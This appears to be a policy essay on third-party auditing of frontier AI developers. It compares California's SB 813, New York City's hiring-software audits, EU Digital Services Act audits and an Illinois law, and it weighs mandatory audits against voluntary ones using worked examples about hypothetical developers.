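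Even an insurer willing to cover a developer has a financial reason to prevent losses only up to the policy limit. Suppose Alder buys a policy that pays at most $500 million, and Alder's model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $500,000. A $1.5 million audit that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $50 million a year but the insurer's expected payout by only $250,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

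Investors' losses are limited too, because shareholders can lose no more than they put in. A fund might still want an audit before it buys a large stake, since a hidden safety problem could ruin the company. But the fund may also want the next model released quickly, and it can sell its shares.

A government is an unusual customer because it is also responsible for public safety, so it could ask a supplier about risks that would not worry a bank.

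### California's SB 813

SB 813 changed so much in the legislature that summaries of it conflict. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) prints the enacted text beneath a summary that still describes a state AI commission, which legislators had dropped from the bill.

| Version | Who would recognise auditors | Effect of an audit in court |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | Attorney general, for three years at a time | A certified model's developer presumed to have taken reasonable care |
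| June 2026 version | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using criteria from a new commission that would also set minimum and advanced safety standards | None specified |
| Enacted in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Relevant but not conclusive |

Under the enacted law, the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The licensed bodies in the FRONTIER Act have the same name, but California's designation is closer to a recommendation than a licence. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from its clients' control. A client may pay market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

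Each designated IVO must report every year on its methods, governance and funding. It does not have to report what it found at any developer, and SB 813 does not require anyone to publish an audit's results.

The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". The law states that nothing in the new chapter requires a company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before it develops, deploys or operates AI in California.

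The court clause gives developers a modest reason to volunteer for audits. Suppose criminals use Dogwood's model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues. Dogwood shows that it was audited under a standard identified under SB 813. The court must treat that fact as relevant, but the jury can still find that Dogwood was careless. The hospital could also use the audit against Dogwood if the audit listed weaknesses that the company had not fixed.

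This probably changes little, because a judge would usually have admitted a competent audit as evidence of care anyway. The clause also depends on a standard that may not exist for some time. The enacted law has the agency consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for auditors, and has working groups help identify standards. But unlike the June version, it does not direct anyone to adopt safety standards for AI models.

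The early version offered developers much more protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a developer sued over an injury or property damage would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if an approved private body had certified the model by the time of the injury. The hospital would then have had to prove that Dogwood was careless despite the certificate. This presumption would have brought auditors many clients, but those clients would have wanted whichever auditor was easiest to satisfy. The legislature accepted weaker demand for audits in exchange for a safer rule, since a lax audit helps a developer less under the final clause, which lets the other side attack it in court.

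### What a voluntary client can refuse

A company that volunteers for an audit decides what the auditor may see. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessors who extend a developer's own capacity by designing specialised tests or helping in busy periods. This work is useful, but a developer that buys only such help can truthfully announce that outsiders tested its model even though nobody checked its safety claims.

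An assessor who pushes for more can lose the client. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a contributor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, agreed that this tension is concerning. The contributor wrote that Redwood could survive if developers shut it out because it depends little on official relationships with them. A firm that depends on developers' fees doesn't have that protection. Under a mandate, the client must have an auditor but can still replace a strict one.

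The companies that most need an audit may decline a voluntary one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes this argument about voluntary safety measures generally. Voluntary schemes can also fail by attracting untrustworthy applicants, as happened with website privacy seals. The economist Benjamin Edelman found, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe checked applicants so lightly that its seal attracted sites with something to hide. A stricter rival's seal was some evidence that a site could be trusted. A strict voluntary audit can therefore give customers useful information about the companies that pass it, but it does nothing about careless companies that never apply.

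The economist Steven Shavell described a further problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. If Dogwood has $20 billion in assets and its model contributes to $100 billion of damage, the owners lose at most $20 billion and the victims or taxpayers bear the other $80 billion. Lawsuits, insurance and investors' caution do less to discourage harm beyond that point. A legal duty to be audited applies regardless of how much the company could pay after a disaster.

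### Objections to a mandate

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed AB 1405, the state's register of AI auditors, arguing in a letter that the profession isn't ready. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, quotes the business groups calling the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality, clear standards and real consequences for misconduct.

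The Center for Democracy and Technology, which is outside the industry, shares part of this worry. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

These are good reasons to be cautious about an audit that judges whether a model is safe, but they matter less for the Illinois audit, which checks compliance. Methods also improve with use. In 2024 Anthropic favoured making testing mandatory eventually, but thought industry, government and academics should first try out a testing regime to learn which standards worked. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were already present. In an essay quoted in the committee's analysis, he compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties.

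The Chamber of Commerce also opposed the June version of SB 813 unless amended, although that version would have created some of the standards the letter said were missing. It argued that seven commissioners could not know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission's standards would go through the usual rule-making process, including public comment and judicial review. Both points were fair. The legislature dropped the commission and gave a narrower job to an existing agency, advised by working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. But the objection about expertise applies much less to a law like the Illinois act, which covers one group of risks at perhaps ten companies.

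Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that another trade group, the Business Software Alliance, warned that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 as enacted partly addresses this concern by requiring the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing professional standards and accept reports that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

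Companies also told Senator Wiener's office that SB 53 would force them to file needless documents and reveal trade secrets, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Sharing trade secrets with an auditor bound by confidentiality is less risky than publishing them. The worry about needless documents is more serious, because a cheap audit can become only a check that the right files exist. Requiring auditors to rerun tests and interview staff in private would make that harder, but it would also make audits more expensive.

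Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in start-ups, warned that SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, would stifle "Little Tech". They were mainly worried about its liability rules, but an audit fee can also favour established companies, because it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. The smallest developer that the FRONTIER Act would audit would have spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. Three yearly audits at $1.5 million each would add 0.45 per cent to that spending. For Alder, which has spent $25 billion, they would add 0.018 per cent. The smaller company's percentage increase is 25 times as large, but still far too small to keep a serious competitor out of the market.

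The last objection is that an audit may reassure people more than it should. In his veto message for SB 1047, Governor Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security". He was writing about the bill's scope, but the warning also applies to an audit that Dogwood can pass with a reckless threshold. It applies even more to voluntary audits, because the client chooses the scope. Stating the scope on the audit report's first page, beside the standard and the assurance level, would help with both mandatory and voluntary audits.

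### The audit clauses that California and New York dropped

In July 2025 an Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require yearly audits of whether large developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement stayed in the bill for about six weeks. According to its analysis for the California Legislature, the committee added the audits because Governor Newsom's working group had recommended third-party assessments and because it understood that New York's RAISE Act included audits. The requirement would have taken effect in 2030, to give a new auditing industry time to grow.

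Legislators removed the clause around the end of August to satisfy the bill's opponents. The bill already gave auditors more than four years to prepare, which suggests that opponents objected to more than the shortage of auditors. Transformer described the remaining enforcement as "more 'trust' than 'verify'", because it relied on whistleblowers and whatever incident reports the attorney general could piece together.

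Audit requirements also failed in other California bills. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, audit clauses were removed from SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and from SB 503, a bill on bias in healthcare AI. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which in an earlier version would have required audits of children's companion chatbots. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI.

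New York also dropped a similar audit clause, but probably earlier than some accounts suggest. The July 2025 California analysis treats audits as part of the RAISE Act that both houses had just passed, but it links to version A, an earlier print of the bill. The legislature passed version B in June 2025, and that text appears to have had neither an audit clause nor a whistleblower section. If so, legislators removed the audit before the bill reached Governor Hochul, and the 2026 amendments could not have deleted it. Cooley's comparison, which lists the audit among the things those amendments removed, would then be right that the requirement was dropped but wrong about when.

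### OpenAI's change of position

In August 2025, while SB 53 still had its audit clause, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. According to Transformer, he asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the four-level assurance scheme, suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

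Thirteen months later, OpenAI was asking for binding rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on models' capabilities. He endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, and wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also listed SB 53 and the Illinois act among the state laws OpenAI had supported.

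Lehane would prefer that Congress, rather than the states, require independent technical assessments, because Congress can set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. On 15 September he told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company has supported such a federal mandate.

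This weakens the claim that audits are premature, since a company that would have to undergo them disagrees. But OpenAI also has commercial reasons to prefer a federal law. It already faces an Illinois audit from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would replace that with a single national regime that binds its rivals too. Endorsing the California bills also risked little, because they had already passed the legislature when Lehane announced OpenAI's support. The adequacy assessment and the emergency orders would burden OpenAI much more than a compliance audit, so its position on those will be a better test of its support.

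### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest the United States has to an established mandate for AI audits. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

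The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 30 per cent divided by 50 per cent, or 0.6. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws forbid discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports (4.6 per cent) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3 per cent). The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no report might have no such tool, might have decided its tool fell outside the rules,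 or might have ignored them. An employer might also withhold an unflattering audit and claim that the law didn't apply.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get the data they needed, and the law's narrow definitions excluded many tools.

A December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller was just as critical of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but it had received only two about these tools in about two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters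 of the auditors' test calls.

Complaints were never likely to work, because a rejected candidate seldom knows that software made the decision. Outsiders would likewise seldom know if Dogwood skipped a biological test. The fines were also small, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, though each day of use could count as a separate violation.

### Europe's audits of the largest platforms

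The EU's Digital Services Act takes almost the opposite approach. It requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates each one by name, so a company can't decide for itself that it isn't covered. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, which include assessing and reducing risks to society such as threats to elections or children.

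The rules for auditors are also tighter than those in Illinois. A 2023 Commission regulation requires reasonable assurance. An audit firm may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. If the audit opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will follow each recommendation, or why it won't. If the platform redacts anything for the public, officials still receive the full version.

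Reports on the first 19 services appeared in late 2024, mostly from large accounting firms. A negative conclusion on any one duty makes the whole opinion negative, and negative opinions appear to have been common. So auditors were willing to criticise paying clients. But the rule also makes the overall opinion less informative, because a late form can produce the same verdict as a failure to protect children.

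These audits share a weakness with the Illinois audit. Many of the act's duties are vague, and the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it used to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject a poor benchmark but has few agreed alternatives. If a platform measures its protection of children by how fast it answers complaints, an auditor who accepts that measure may miss harm that nobody reports.

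It is too early to know whether the audits have made platforms safer. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included misleading verification badges and poor access for researchers. It had opened the investigation two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit, so the audits did not prompt it. The Commission's full evaluation of the act is due by November 2027. The auditors' work does not yet seem to have had an official review comparable to the comptroller's in New York.

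| | New York City | EU platforms | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a company is covered | The employer | The European Commission | The developer, using fixed thresholds |
| What the auditor checks | Selection rates, with no passing score | Duties under the act | Section 10, including the developer's own framework |
| Required assurance | None stated | Reasonable | None stated |
| What officials receive | Published summary | Unredacted report | Redacted report |
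| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $500 | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | $1 million |

Illinois will probably get the audits it requires, because its law covers so few companies that a missing report would be easy to notice. But like New York City, it lets companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. The legislature could copy the EU by having the state publish a list of covered developers and requiring any company near the thresholds to show its figures.

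### Combining a mandate with a market

A law can require audits and still let auditors compete to provide them. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, also supports the FRONTIER Act because the act would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods and hold them all to one public standard. Lawmakers who hesitate to mandate audits have several intermediate options.

One option is to delay the start, as SB 53 would have done until 2030 and Illinois does until 2028. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to prepare. New York City put off enforcement twice while officials wrote and revised the rules, and still began without a good way to find violations. An audit law should therefore give an agency tasks with deadlines, such as publishing a draft audit method a year before audits become mandatory and running two trial audits with willing companies. Illinois could use some of the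 work done under SB 813, because California's Government Operations Agency must report its working groups' findings to the legislature.

Lawmakers could also require audits only of the largest developers and leave the rest to the market. Lehane favours limiting frontier rules to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. This would reduce the demand on scarce auditors, but the market puts the least pressure on a company like Birch, which has a powerful model and few customers. It has little revenue to protect and may have investors who want growth above all.

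Protection from lawsuits is a powerful but risky incentive. Suppose Dogwood faces a $200 million claim, and a presumption of reasonable care would cut the claimant's chance of winning from 60 to 40 per cent. The presumption is worth $40 million to Dogwood, so it would gladly pay $1.5 million for the audit, but it would also look for the auditor most likely to pass it. Legislators who offer this protection should limit it to audits at a stated level of assurance by an auditor the developer did not choose. A developer should lose the protection if it withheld evidence or ignored a recommendation that would have prevented the harm.

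The protection should not extend to punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award them in smaller cases where a much larger disaster could easily have happened. No court can make a company pay in full for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, so these cases may be the only chance to make it pay for the risk it took. If an audit shielded developers from punitive damages in such cases, it would remove the deterrent where it is most needed.

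Governments can also require their suppliers to be audited. American defence contracting shows why such checks are needed. From the end of 2017, many contractors had to meet a list of cybersecurity requirements, but mostly vouched for their own compliance. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet them. The department has since begun to phase in certification by outside assessors, which was due to become a condition of some contracts from November 2026.

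A government agency could make an AAL-2 audit of the whole company a condition of its contract with an AI developer. If the agency required only a test of the product it buys, the developer could submit a carefully checked chatbot while running a riskier model internally. AI developers want government customers badly enough for such a condition to work. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their chatbots for $1.

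A developer could still turn the contract down, so procurement can't replace a mandate. But states could still use it if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, because the bill lets them set rules for their own AI purchases. California could then require any frontier developer that sells to the state to have an assessment by an IVO designated under SB 813. The provision in SB 813 that audits aren't compulsory applies only to its own chapter, so it wouldn't block a separate purchasing rule.
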